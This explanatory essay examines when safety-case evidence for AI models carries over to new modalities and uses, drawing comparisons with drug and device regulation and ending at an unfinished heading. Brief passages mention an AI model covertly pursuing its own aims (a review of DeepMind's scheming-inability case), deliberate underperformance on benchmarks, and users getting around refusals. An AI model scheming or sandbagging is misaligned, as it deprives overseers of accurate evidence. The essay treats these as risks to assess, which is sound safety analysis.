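# When Safety Evidence for an AI System Carries Over to a New Modality or Use

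## Safety cases, modalities and deployment contexts

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue from evidence that it is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, and in the last few years AI developers and governments have begun writing them for large AI models. Those models seldom stay in the setting where their developers tested them. A developer may add speech or vision to a text model or let a chatbot send emails and run programs, and a hospital may start using a general assistant. Each time, someone has to decide how much of the old safety evidence still applies and what new evidence to ask for. Regulators of drugs and medical devices have made much the same decision for decades.

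Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) trace the history of safety cases in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, and other industries followed after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion and the Clapham rail crash. The rationale was that a regulator can set the goal, but the people who build and run a system know best how to reach it and should have to argue that they have. Habli and colleagues concede that robust evidence for the method's effectiveness is lacking. Industries adopt it because it looks sensible, and when applied carelessly it becomes a paperwork exercise.

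Safety cases are new to AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began a programme of safety case sketches in 2024. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) now calls for a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which, without countermeasures, it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

### The parts of a safety case

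The parts of a safety case are easier to see with a machine than with a language model. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a manual from the Safety-Critical Systems Club for drawing safety cases as diagrams, uses the example of an industrial press. The claim, a statement that is either true or false, is at the top of the diagram. It says that the press is acceptably safe to operate within one named plant. The argument is below it and connects smaller claims to the main one. In this example, the press is safe if its owner has dealt with every identified operating hazard and complied with the applicable safety rules. One hazard is that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands. Two smaller claims address this hazard, one that a cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and the other that the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. The evidence is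 at the bottom, where an inspection report supports the claim about the cage. The diagram also shows that the claim about halting still needs more argument.

The stated context is easier to overlook. In the example, it consists of the design of the press, the way people operate it, and the plant, each with a reference to the document that defines it.

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply the same four parts to AI and call them objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Their sample objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who has access to it. It also states how long the case holds, which uses it excludes, and which later changes would call for an updated case.

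### Why the context belongs to the claim

Suppose the owner sells the press to a factory in another town. The cage goes with it, and the cage's inspection report is still valid if nobody damaged the cage on the way. But the list of operating hazards was written for the first plant's floor plan, training and shifts, and the new plant may have a walkway right behind the drive machinery. The old evidence supports the claim that the press is safe in the first plant, but not the claim that it is safe in general. Likewise, in the SCSC notation, a context attached to a claim applies to the entire argument beneath that claim. Moving the press to a new plant therefore means rechecking every branch of that argument, even if a quick look shows that most still hold.

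Using evidence from the old plant to draw a conclusion about the new one is extrapolation. For an AI system, the old plant corresponds to the reference setting and the new plant to the target setting. The reference setting is the modality and deployment context in which the developer gathered the evidence. A modality is a form of input or output, such as text, images, speech or video. The deployment context is who uses the system, for what purpose, with which tools and under what supervision.

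Extrapolation is harder to check for an AI model than for a press. Prompts, retrieved documents, tools and the user's way of working all shape a model's behaviour, and Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* that nobody can assess its safety separately from these factors. Inspectors can also see whether the cage around a press is still there, but they have no comparable way, or none they can yet rely on, to inspect a model's refusal to explain how to make a bomb. They find out whether the model still refuses mainly by asking it.

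*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much a safety case can depend on a deployment context it leaves unstated. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. The argument covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not define the system's boundaries. The reviewers modelled a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. The reviewers judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model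 lacks the relevant skills on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in deployment.

The two verdicts rest on the same test results and differ because the second claim covers a setting that the tests did not. Both verdicts call for some caution because the reviewers set out to find fault, had little contact with DeepMind and gave their ratings in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to make a decision or meant it as research.

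Almost anyone can use present-day assistants for almost any purpose, and Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases for them to have a correspondingly wide scope. They also point out that a scope this wide makes it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually. A developer who states the context broadly enough to include hospital patients may therefore not have assessed the specific risks to them. Habli and colleagues distinguish between asking whether a general model endangers society, largely in isolation from any particular deployment, and asking whether a particular system is safe where it is used. Most work on safety cases for advanced AI has addressed the first question. The second might concern a program that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care, where an unneeded drug to raise blood pressure could harm a patient whose blood pressure is already high. A good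 answer to the first question is one component of the argument for a particular system, but it cannot replace that argument, because the hazard comes from the ward as much as from the model.

Safety engineers add that a safety case is meant to last as long as the system does. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. On this view, a developer who extends a system to a new setting is revising a safety case begun at the design stage and developed since, and should be able to look up why the earlier version held. A developer who has recorded only passed tests has much less information to work from.

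### Three kinds of claim

A safety case for an AI model usually combines different kinds of claims, and a change of setting may affect each kind differently. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes claims of inability, trustworthiness and control.

A capability claim is a claim that an AI system is unable to cause a particular harm. To support it, testers list the ways the system or its users could cause the harm, design substitute tasks that anyone causing it in those ways would have to be able to do, and show that the system fails these tasks even after being trained on them. Clymer and colleagues want the claim to hold in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. A claim that meets this standard should carry over to new deployment settings, since a model that fails under the most favourable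 conditions is unlikely to succeed under worse ones. It may not carry over if the system itself changes. For example, a text model's failure to help with a laboratory procedure is weak evidence about what it can do once it can look at photographs of the equipment.

A behaviour claim is that the system could do the harm but will not, for example because it refuses. The evidence is a record of good behaviour in many test situations, and the claim assumes that this behaviour will continue. Clymer and colleagues name two threats to that assumption. Conditions in use may differ from those in testing, which they call distribution shift, and rare inputs that testing missed may trigger very bad behaviour. Some shift occurs even if the developer changes nothing. For example, the users of a popular assistant may together put far more effort into getting round its refusals than the testers did. A new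 modality or a new group of users adds to this shift.

A safeguard claim states that filters, access limits or monitoring around the system will prevent or catch the harm. Here the setting is part of the claim from the start. A filter that scans typed text catches nothing in a spoken conversation unless some other program first turns the speech into text, and then it depends on how good the transcript is. Safeguard claims also contain a capability claim, because they assume that neither the model nor its users are able to get round the safeguard. (Clymer and colleagues have a fourth category, in which trusted AI advisers vouch for other AI systems. It rests on a behaviour claim about the advisers.)

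Other authors group these arguments differently. Google treats a model below its capability thresholds as acceptable because it should lack the necessary abilities, which is a capability claim. For models above the thresholds, it relies on "deployment mitigations", a category that combines behaviour and safeguards by including both safety training and monitoring. Lee and colleagues class refusal policies and limits on tool access together as restrictions on what a system can do. Their grouping is harmless for many purposes, but it hides a difference that matters for extrapolation. An engineer can confirm in a minute that a tool is still switched off, but has no equally quick way to check that a system will still refuse.

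### Four kinds of change, and their medical counterparts

Four kinds of change take an AI system out of its reference setting. A new input modality may let requests through in forms that safety training never covered. A new output modality can let answers do harm in new ways, through a tone of voice or a realistic picture. With new tools or more autonomy, the system's mistakes become bad actions rather than bad advice. New users or a new purpose can change what counts as a safe answer, even when the software stays the same.

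Medicine has rules for comparable changes. A drug regulator approves a medicine for particular diseases, patient groups and doses, and does not certify it as safe in general. A device regulator likewise clears or approves a product for its intended use, which covers its purpose, users and conditions of use. A company that wants to extend the use of its product must either explain why the existing evidence covers the new case or provide new evidence.

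| Change to the AI system | Example | Nearest medical case |
|---|---|---|
| New input modality | A text model accepts speech or photographs | A modified device |
| New output modality | It answers aloud or with images | A modified device |
| New tools or autonomy | It books, sends or buys without asking first | A modified device, perhaps with a new use |
| New users or purpose | Children use it, or a bank adopts it for advice | New patients, or new diseases |

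The pairing is rough. An approved drug stays the same when it is given to children or to people with another disease, whereas a modified device is a different product, even though its patients may be the same. Adding a modality resembles modifying a device, but developers often do it by training the model further, which can change behaviour they didn't intend to affect. Replacing an infusion pump's battery, by comparison, is less likely to affect its alarm.

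### A text assistant on a clinic's telephone line

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a developer offers a text assistant that adults use through an app for writing, study and everyday questions. Before release, testers asked it for help with dangerous projects, such as making explosives, and counted how often it refused. They also wrote to it as people in distress, some of them hinting at suicide, and checked whether its answers addressed the danger and directed the person to help. The safety case makes two behaviour claims, that the assistant refuses dangerous requests and that it responds safely to people in distress. It also makes a capability claim, that the assistant cannot give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and a safeguard claim about a filter that scans every exchange. All the evidence comes from typed English.

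The developer then adds speech input and speech output to the assistant, so both modalities change together. Months later, a clinic puts the voice assistant on its telephone line to answer patients' questions, book appointments and pass urgent calls to a nurse. Many callers are ill or frightened, and some are children calling on behalf of a parent. The assistant can now write to the appointment book, and callers have no screen where they can reread an answer or follow a link.

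The clinic may struggle to learn what the old evidence covers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a similar decision at a fictional robotics company that wants a general AI model to write its product code. Such customers would benefit from a safety case for the model, on which they could build their own, but developers do not currently supply one. If the clinic obtained a document of the kind that Buhl and colleagues describe, it should check the list of excluded uses. Their example of an excluded use is medical diagnosis, and a telephone line that answers questions about symptoms comes close to that.

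Nobody has shown whether the assistant is safe on the telephone. The developer could carry the text evidence over unless it sees a reason to think the risk has grown, which the European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI allows to some extent. It could test only what may differ, as drug companies do when they collect bridging evidence, a smaller set of new data used to check whether the old results hold in the new setting. A stricter view, with support in medical device law, is that a clinic's telephone line is a new intended use and the assessment must start again. Or the developer and a regulator could agree in advance on the planned changes and the test each must pass, as medical device makers in the United States can do with a predetermined change control plan.

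## Carrying evidence over without full retesting

The least demanding rule for an extended system is to keep the old evidence until someone finds a reason to doubt it. AI developers already follow a version of this rule within families of models. A developer often offers a large model alongside smaller, cheaper ones and tests the large one most thoroughly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, a short public document on the model's uses, limits and test results, shows the reasoning most clearly. Google had tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of the critical capability levels in Google's safety framework. Gemini 3 Flash is less capable, so Google relied on the Pro results for Flash as well.

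Suppose that causing a certain harm takes a level of skill T, and let C be a model's skill at causing it. If tests of the stronger model show that C(stronger) < T, and a comparison of the two models shows that C(weaker) ≤ C(stronger), then C(weaker) < T. The conclusion depends on both measurements being accurate.

Carrying evidence over also saves experts' time. Automated tests are quick, but stronger evidence comes from experts who try to draw dangerous help out of a model, or from trials in which novices attempt a task with and without it. If the strongest model in a family showed no dangerous capability in those tests, repeating them on a weaker one will almost certainly give the same result and leave experts less time to test the next strong model. The weaker model also offers little to an attacker who can already use the stronger one. The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk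 on the website of the research group FAR.AI, says that if Anthropic can show its largest model, Opus, to be safe and puts similar protections on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it should have very little left to do for those two.

Developers call this method a relative capability assessment. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes two ways to use it. A developer can show that the new model is broadly weaker than one it considers safe even without safeguards. Or it can show that the new model is about as strong as one that safeguards have made safe, as long as it puts similar safeguards on the new model. If it can show neither, the developer moves on to more laborious tests of particular dangerous skills or to simulations of an attack.

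### The European test for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU gave the argument official standing on 10 July 2025, when it published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed it. The relevant rules are in Appendix 2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute republishes online. The chapter covers only the most advanced models and "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could spread on a large scale. Every signatory must assess four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

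A developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, and starts by choosing a "safe reference model". This model must have passed the chapter's full risk assessment, and the AI Office, which oversees these rules for the Commission, must have received the report on it. A model on the market before the chapter appeared can qualify without that assessment. In both cases the developer must have sufficient knowledge of the model's design, abilities, tendencies and protections, and no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. Developers are assumed to have this knowledge of their own models.

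The new model is "similarly safe or safer" than the reference if it meets three conditions:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer foresees no materially different scenario in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on any of a set of quick, up-to-date benchmarks. These must cover general abilities and abilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
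3. The developer knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or protections that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has risen.

For the second and third conditions, the developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference. The procedure resembles substantial equivalence, by which US medical device makers show that a new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale.

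The developer then need not bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk, give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to help monitor it, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for the developer's most capable models. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and show the AI Office that the comparison is justified, and it must still update its report if a material change undermines the case for safety.

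These reductions in testing mostly remove outside scrutiny. The developer chooses the reference, runs the benchmarks and decides whether a difference is material, and nobody independent has to test the new model. The AI Office sees the justification and can object to it. The exemption for older models also looks generous. It probably matters little for large models, since few new ones score as low as those of mid-2025, but a small speech model might.

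A reference model can later lose its status, for example because someone discovers a danger that the original tests missed. The developer then has six months to find another safe reference for the models that depended on it, or to complete all the work it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the developer to withdraw those models in the meantime. However, the chapter elsewhere requires a developer that finds a risk unacceptable to act on it before proceeding, by restricting or recalling the model if necessary. The six-month period is therefore safe only if the developer quickly checks whether the dependent models share the reference model's fault.

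### Google's audio models

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (March 2026) applies the argument to a model for live conversation, which accepts audio, images, video and text and replies in speech or text. For the severe harms in its safety framework, Google relied on its evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, then its most generally capable model, which had reached no critical capability level. Google's assessments had shown that Flash Live was less capable, so it was confident that Flash Live was unlikely to reach one either.

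Gemini 3.1 Pro was a fair reference for inputs, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the model also accepts text, audio, images and video. But there is little published evidence that Flash Live is "less capable". The Flash Live card reports scores on three audio benchmarks: 36.1% on long spoken conversations, 95.9% on reasoning about speech, and 90.8% on travel bookings that require a series of software commands. The charts compare Flash Live only with other audio models, not with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The score for reasoning about speech also depends on settings, falling from 95.9% to 70.5% when the model does only minimal reasoning.

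The card has even less on behaviour. Google lists the content the model should not produce, including encouragement of suicide and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. It describes the kinds of safety evaluation it carried out but publishes no results. Google built Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card for risks and protections.

In June, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) still relied on the claim that the new speech translator was less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The August version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), adds two transcription models and a second reference model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google now argues that none of the audio models has meaningful new capabilities relevant to its thresholds, or performs materially better in those areas than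 the two reference models. This is a better test, because a model can be weaker overall and still have one dangerous skill that its reference lacks. But the card contains no figures for this comparison either. None of these cards cites the European Code, and any fuller justification that Google sent to the AI Office would be confidential.

### What a weaker model can still do wrong

The inference is strongest for capability claims, and it is hard to fault for a translation or transcription model, but it needs the right comparison. Suppose a reference model scores 90 on scientific reasoning and 40 on finding faults in photographs of a laboratory set-up, while its sibling scores 70 and 55. The sibling has the lower average, 62.5 against 65, but would give more help to a novice doing laboratory work. It would fail the Code's second condition, which allows no single score to be higher than the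 reference model's, but only if the developer included a test with photographs. The chapter does tell developers to evaluate models in the modalities relevant to the risk.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members benefit from the shortcut, makes an exception on the same grounds. It advises that a new modality that could help with biological laboratory work may warrant thorough assessment, even if the model's general scores are well below the best. A longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once, might need no extra tests if it gives an attacker nothing new. The Forum also warns that benchmarks often connect only indirectly to real harm, and that a low score may come from a refusal or deliberate underperformance rather than inability.

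A safety conclusion carried over from another system also cannot be better supported than the original. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro found only weak support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant skills in deployment. If Google had extended that claim to a smaller model in the same family, the support would have been no stronger, even if the smaller model had clearly scored lower on benchmarks.

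Claims about behaviour are different, because more capable models are not generally better or worse behaved. Whether a model refuses a request depends on how its developer trained it, and further training for speech may weaken refusals that held in text. Less capable models may even present a greater risk in some areas. The Code's chapter lists a tendency to produce misinformation and a lack of reliability among the sources of systemic risk, and a weaker model would probably be worse on both. Google inferred from Gemini 3 Pro that Gemini 3 Flash lacked severe capabilities, but it tested Flash directly for content safety and reported results similar to or better than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

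The Code's third condition covers tendencies and protections, so the European test as written is broader than a ranking by capability. The word "known" weakens the condition, because the second condition requires only benchmarks of ability, and a developer that has never tested refusals in speech knows of no difference between speech and text. The developer could still fail the third condition if it should have foreseen a problem, and published evidence that refusals weaken in speech would make ignorance a poor excuse. But the condition would be much stronger if developers had to measure behaviour as well as ability.

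Whether a safeguard claim carries over depends on whether the developer puts a similar safeguard on the new model. A filter for speech transcripts is a different safeguard from a filter for typed text, even if both apply the same rules. The Forum's report does not cover methods for assessing new safeguards or for judging whether a model's aims and behaviour are what its developer intended.

Some harms exist only in speech or images. A text-only model cannot imitate a relative's voice on the telephone or produce a realistic picture of an event that never happened. For such harms, the comparison C(weaker) ≤ C(stronger) may be false, even if the larger model is much better at science. The Code's first condition should prevent a developer from reusing the evidence in such cases, because the new output creates a materially different scenario. But the condition applies only to systemic risks. Large-scale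 manipulation by voice would count, but a tone that frightens a sick caller into ignoring good advice probably would not.

The developer of the clinic's telephone assistant could reasonably carry over the claim about biological weapons if it showed that the speech version scores no higher than the text version on relevant tests, and that speaking and listening give a novice no new kind of help. It could not use the same argument for the refusals, the responses to people in distress or the filter.

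### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

People who favour carrying evidence over often point to the alternative of requiring official approval for every new model, modality or use. AI would then have something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Americans argued about this idea for much of 2026. In May, the presidential adviser Kevin Hassett said that the administration was studying a process to release certain AI models only once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

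The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to models before release. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review, and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the final version cut this to 30. By July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposal was based on FINRA, the body through which the US securities industry polices its own brokers.

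Opponents of drug-style approval worry most about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug. According to the essay, the FDA approved the drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. Much of the example concerns new uses for a drug already on sale, so it bears directly on how much evidence should be needed to extend an approval to a new use.

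The essay adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop and register, but an AI model may be released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. A drug also has a specific use that a trial can test, while a general model has countless uses, most of them harmless. Requiring approval would favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and in the United States it might violate the constitutional protection of speech. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar case to other governments in September. IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026) quotes his prediction that new models, which companies now release every two months, would get stuck in a long queue. He was willing to consider audits and disclosure requirements, and thought governments could regulate products after they had succeeded and their effects were clearer.

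The idea still has prominent supporters. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies today's AI systems, wants FDA-style approval, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). He proposed it in an October podcast, where he said that a drug company does roughly a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA and argued that AI should face at least a requirement of that kind (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026).

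The objection about delay is strong against a process that takes years, but much weaker against a few weeks of tests. The European chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. Four weeks is less than a tenth of the life of a model that lasts ten months, but almost half of a two-month release cycle, so a developer that had to run such tests one after another for every small variant would be slowed noticeably. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that the main cost of drug approval comes from the experiments before the regulator's decision. A faster agency would therefore help less than a rule that spares companies unnecessary experiments.

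The objection about countless uses applies mainly to general models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor and takes no position on whether to create a new agency. It finds that the FDA's approach best fits AI products with a particular purpose, because a regulator can check whether they are safe and effective. For the underlying general model, it suggests that it may be impossible to list the possible harms in advance. A clinic's telephone line has few purposes and identifiable callers, so it is one of the easier cases.

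The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, recommends requiring approval for both general models and their uses in high-risk fields. Developers would have to demonstrate a model's safety before selling it, and existing agencies would review the high-risk uses. Developers would also document planned and foreseeable changes. The institute admits that the cost could entrench large companies, that the FDA mostly assesses products in narrow contexts, and that regulators may depend too much on industry expertise. It suggests lighter requirements for small companies with few users. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that hospitals build for themselves. He thinks regulators should neither treat these systems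 as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

Of the writers discussed here, Carpenter and Ezell are the most doubtful about approval for general models, and delay is only one of their reasons. They define approval as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to block a product. It works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, knows most of what can go wrong and can see whether the company has done the tests. Advanced AI meets these conditions poorly, since anyone along the supply chain can modify a model and nobody has a settled list of its harms. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) accepts much of this but makes an exception for cyberattacks. Whether a model can exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, so a government could make review compulsory there first.

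Regulating later, as Sacks prefers, also has problems. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. AI Now likewise finds that the FDA's influence over companies drops sharply once a product is on sale. Both findings support collecting evidence for a new use before that use begins. The FDA gained its present powers gradually. In 1906, US law gave the federal government no veto over most new drugs. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving AI may not exist yet but could develop through lighter rules and better tests. They caution that the worst harms might occur before the lessons have been learned.

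Even a full approval system would not settle how much evidence to carry over. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as new, and that a model with nearly the same design and data as an approved one might not count. An FDA for AI would then need its own version of the "similarly safe or safer" test, and the regulator, rather than the developer, would judge whether a difference matters.

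## Testing only what may differ when a drug goes to new patients

Drug regulators also have to judge which differences matter. A company that has tested a medicine in one group of patients often wants to sell it to another, such as children or patients abroad. Since the 1990s, regulators have mostly let the company rely on its old trials as far as it can show that the new patients resemble the old ones, and run only the new tests needed to fill the gaps.

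This position places the burden of proof differently from the European Code for AI models, which may let a developer proceed without ever having looked for a difference in behaviour. A drug company that has never studied how children respond to its drug must explain how it will deal with that gap in its evidence.

### Patients in another country

Drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued one of these guidelines, E5, as *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998). Until then, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States had often made companies repeat most of their foreign trials locally, in case ethnic differences changed a drug's effects. This delayed treatments and wasted money, since many drugs work much the same everywhere.

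E5 uses the term "ethnic factors" broadly, to cover both intrinsic factors such as genes, body weight and kidney function, and extrinsic ones such as diet, smoking, local medical practice and how reliably patients take their pills.

The regulator first checks whether the foreign trials meet its own standards, because a badly run trial is unreliable even if its patients resemble local ones. If the trials pass, the regulator should ask only for the extra data it needs to decide whether the results apply to local patients. It may require a bridging study, which tests the drug's effects, safety or dose in the new region so that the regulator can rely on the foreign results. One successful study is usually enough.

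How much bridging evidence the regulator needs depends on how sensitive the drug is to ethnic factors. Suppose people in the new region break a drug down more slowly, so that the same pill gives them a 30% higher concentration in the blood. This matters little if the drug's effects hardly change across that range, but it could make patients seriously ill if the effects climb steeply or the effective dose is close to a harmful one. E5 therefore counts a flat response curve and a wide range of workable doses as signs that a drug is insensitive, along with several routes by which the body can clear it, because a genetic difference in one route then has less effect. A drug is more likely to be sensitive if the body clears it mainly through one enzyme that varies between people, if patients usually take it alongside other medicines, or if people tend to misuse it, as they do painkillers and tranquillisers.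 No single property is decisive, and EMA acknowledges that the choice of study is a matter of judgement.

A company can skip the bridging study if the drug is insensitive and doctors in both regions practise medicine and run trials in similar ways. It can also skip the study if the drug is sensitive, but the two populations are ethnically similar and experience with related drugs shows that those drugs behave alike in both.

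If the drug is sensitive and the populations differ, a small study may still be enough, provided medical practice is similar and doctors in the new region know this class of drug. In this study, the company gives the drug to local patients under controlled conditions and measures a short-term effect that reflects the drug's activity, such as a fall in blood pressure.

A controlled clinical trial is usually necessary if the right dose is in doubt, the class of drug is unfamiliar, medical practice differs, or the regulator has little experience with trials from the original region. The trial is often a dose-response study, which compares several fixed doses. The company will generally also need such a trial if early data suggest that patients in the new region respond differently. Such differences occur, for example, with ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug, which lower blood pressure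 less in Black patients.

If the bridging study finds a similar dose, benefit and level of harm, the foreign evidence carries over. It can often carry over even if the new population needs a different dose, as long as patients do about as well on that dose. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to run further trials. A study may confirm the benefit but be too small to confirm the rate of side effects. E5 estimates that detecting a serious side effect that occurs in 1% of patients takes about 300 patients. With 300 patients, the chance of seeing no case is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

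Japan now relies heavily on foreign evidence for children's medicines. According to *Clinical data required for the approval of pediatric pharmaceuticals in Japan*, just 18.1% of the approvals it examined were based only on Japanese studies.

### From adults to children

Extending evidence to children is harder than extending it to adults abroad, because children's organs are still developing and because researchers should enrol children in trials only when necessary. Before the late 1990s, most drugs that American doctors gave to children had no FDA approval for that use, according to *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*. A 1994 FDA rule, quoted by Yao in *ICH E11A*, had made approval easier by letting companies rely on adult trials for proof of benefit if the course of the disease and the drug's effects were "sufficiently similar" in children.

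ICH has since turned this test into a procedure, the guideline E11A, which its regulators adopted in August 2024. EMA's *ICH E11A Guideline on pediatric extrapolation* (2024) took effect in the EU the following January. The company first writes an "extrapolation concept", which reviews what researchers know and do not know about how similar the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response to treatment are between the original and new patients.

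The company compares the disease's causes, symptoms and progression in the two groups of patients. Many causes of heart failure in adults differ from those in children, but heart failure from dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, is similar in both. A company could therefore extrapolate from adults to children for heart failure caused by dilated cardiomyopathy, but not for heart failure in general.

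Pharmacology covers how the drug acts and what the body does to it. A baby's liver and kidneys are immature, so a dose adjusted only for weight may leave too much of the drug in the blood.

The response to treatment is the benefit that a given dose of a drug produces. If a drug acts only on a receptor that does not exist in the first six months of life, no dose will help a three-month-old.

E11A treats all of these similarities as matters of degree, so it drops the FDA's earlier categories of complete, partial and no extrapolation. This allows for borderline cases but leaves more to the judgement of companies and regulators.

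Similarity between adults and children also needs evidence, for example from trials of related drugs in children, animal studies or patient records. Expert opinion is generally not enough unless someone has assessed the strength of the evidence behind it. Statistically compatible results in adults and children are not enough either. Suppose a drug raises the share of adults who improve by 30 percentage points over placebo, with a confidence interval of 25 to 35, and a small study in children finds a rise of 10 points, with an interval of −15 to 35. The intervals overlap only because the study in children is too small to show whether the drug works as well in them as in adults or doesn't work at all.

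Drug companies have made mistakes by assuming that two conditions were similar. Yao describes trials of four drugs in children with bladder problems caused by nerve damage, of which only oxybutynin worked. For the other three, the companies based their doses on blood levels in adults with overactive bladder, but the children ended up with lower levels than the adults. The drugs may have failed because the doses were too low or because the two conditions differ. The companies had not considered whether the conditions were similar enough for adult blood levels to be the right target.

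The "extrapolation plan" follows the concept and sets out the studies needed to fill the gaps. One of the least demanding options is exposure matching. If the disease and the response to treatment are similar in children and adults, a dose that gives children the adult blood concentration should also give them the same average benefit. The company then only has to find that dose, which it can do by taking blood samples from a fairly small number of children.

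If f may be different in children, the company also has to measure the benefit in them. It might study a biological marker of the drug's effect or, where the doubts are greatest, run a randomised trial. Including adult data in the statistical analysis can sometimes make that trial smaller. If the original measure of benefit does not work in the new group, as with a six-minute walking test for babies, the company has to choose another measure and show how it relates to the first. In a few cases the existing evidence is so strong that no new study is necessary.

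Under E11A, companies should decide what will count as a match before they run an exposure-matching study. Otherwise, they could call almost any result close enough. Burckart's *Pediatric Extrapolation in FDA Submissions* reports that only 8% of past trials of this kind set acceptance criteria in advance, and that some exposure-matching studies in infants failed.

### Separate evidence on side effects

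A drug can give children the same benefit as adults but harm them differently. Corticosteroids, for example, can slow a child's growth, which no trial in adults could reveal. For this reason, regulators long refused to extrapolate safety from adults to children. One of Burckart's slides is titled "Pediatric Safety is Not Extrapolated", and another shows that side effects of HIV drugs occur at different rates in adults and children.

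E11A relaxes this rule. A company may now use adult safety data to decide how much to collect from children, but it has to justify this separately from its argument about benefit. It should consider collecting more if the drug belongs to a new class, if the effective dose is close to a harmful one, or if the drug has known side effects that depend on age. EMA discourages companies from picking an arbitrary number of children for the safety study, and says the number should follow from what is still uncertain. Some long-term effects may need study after approval. Occasionally, the safety data a company collects while studying dose or benefit will be enough.

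### Epilepsy drugs

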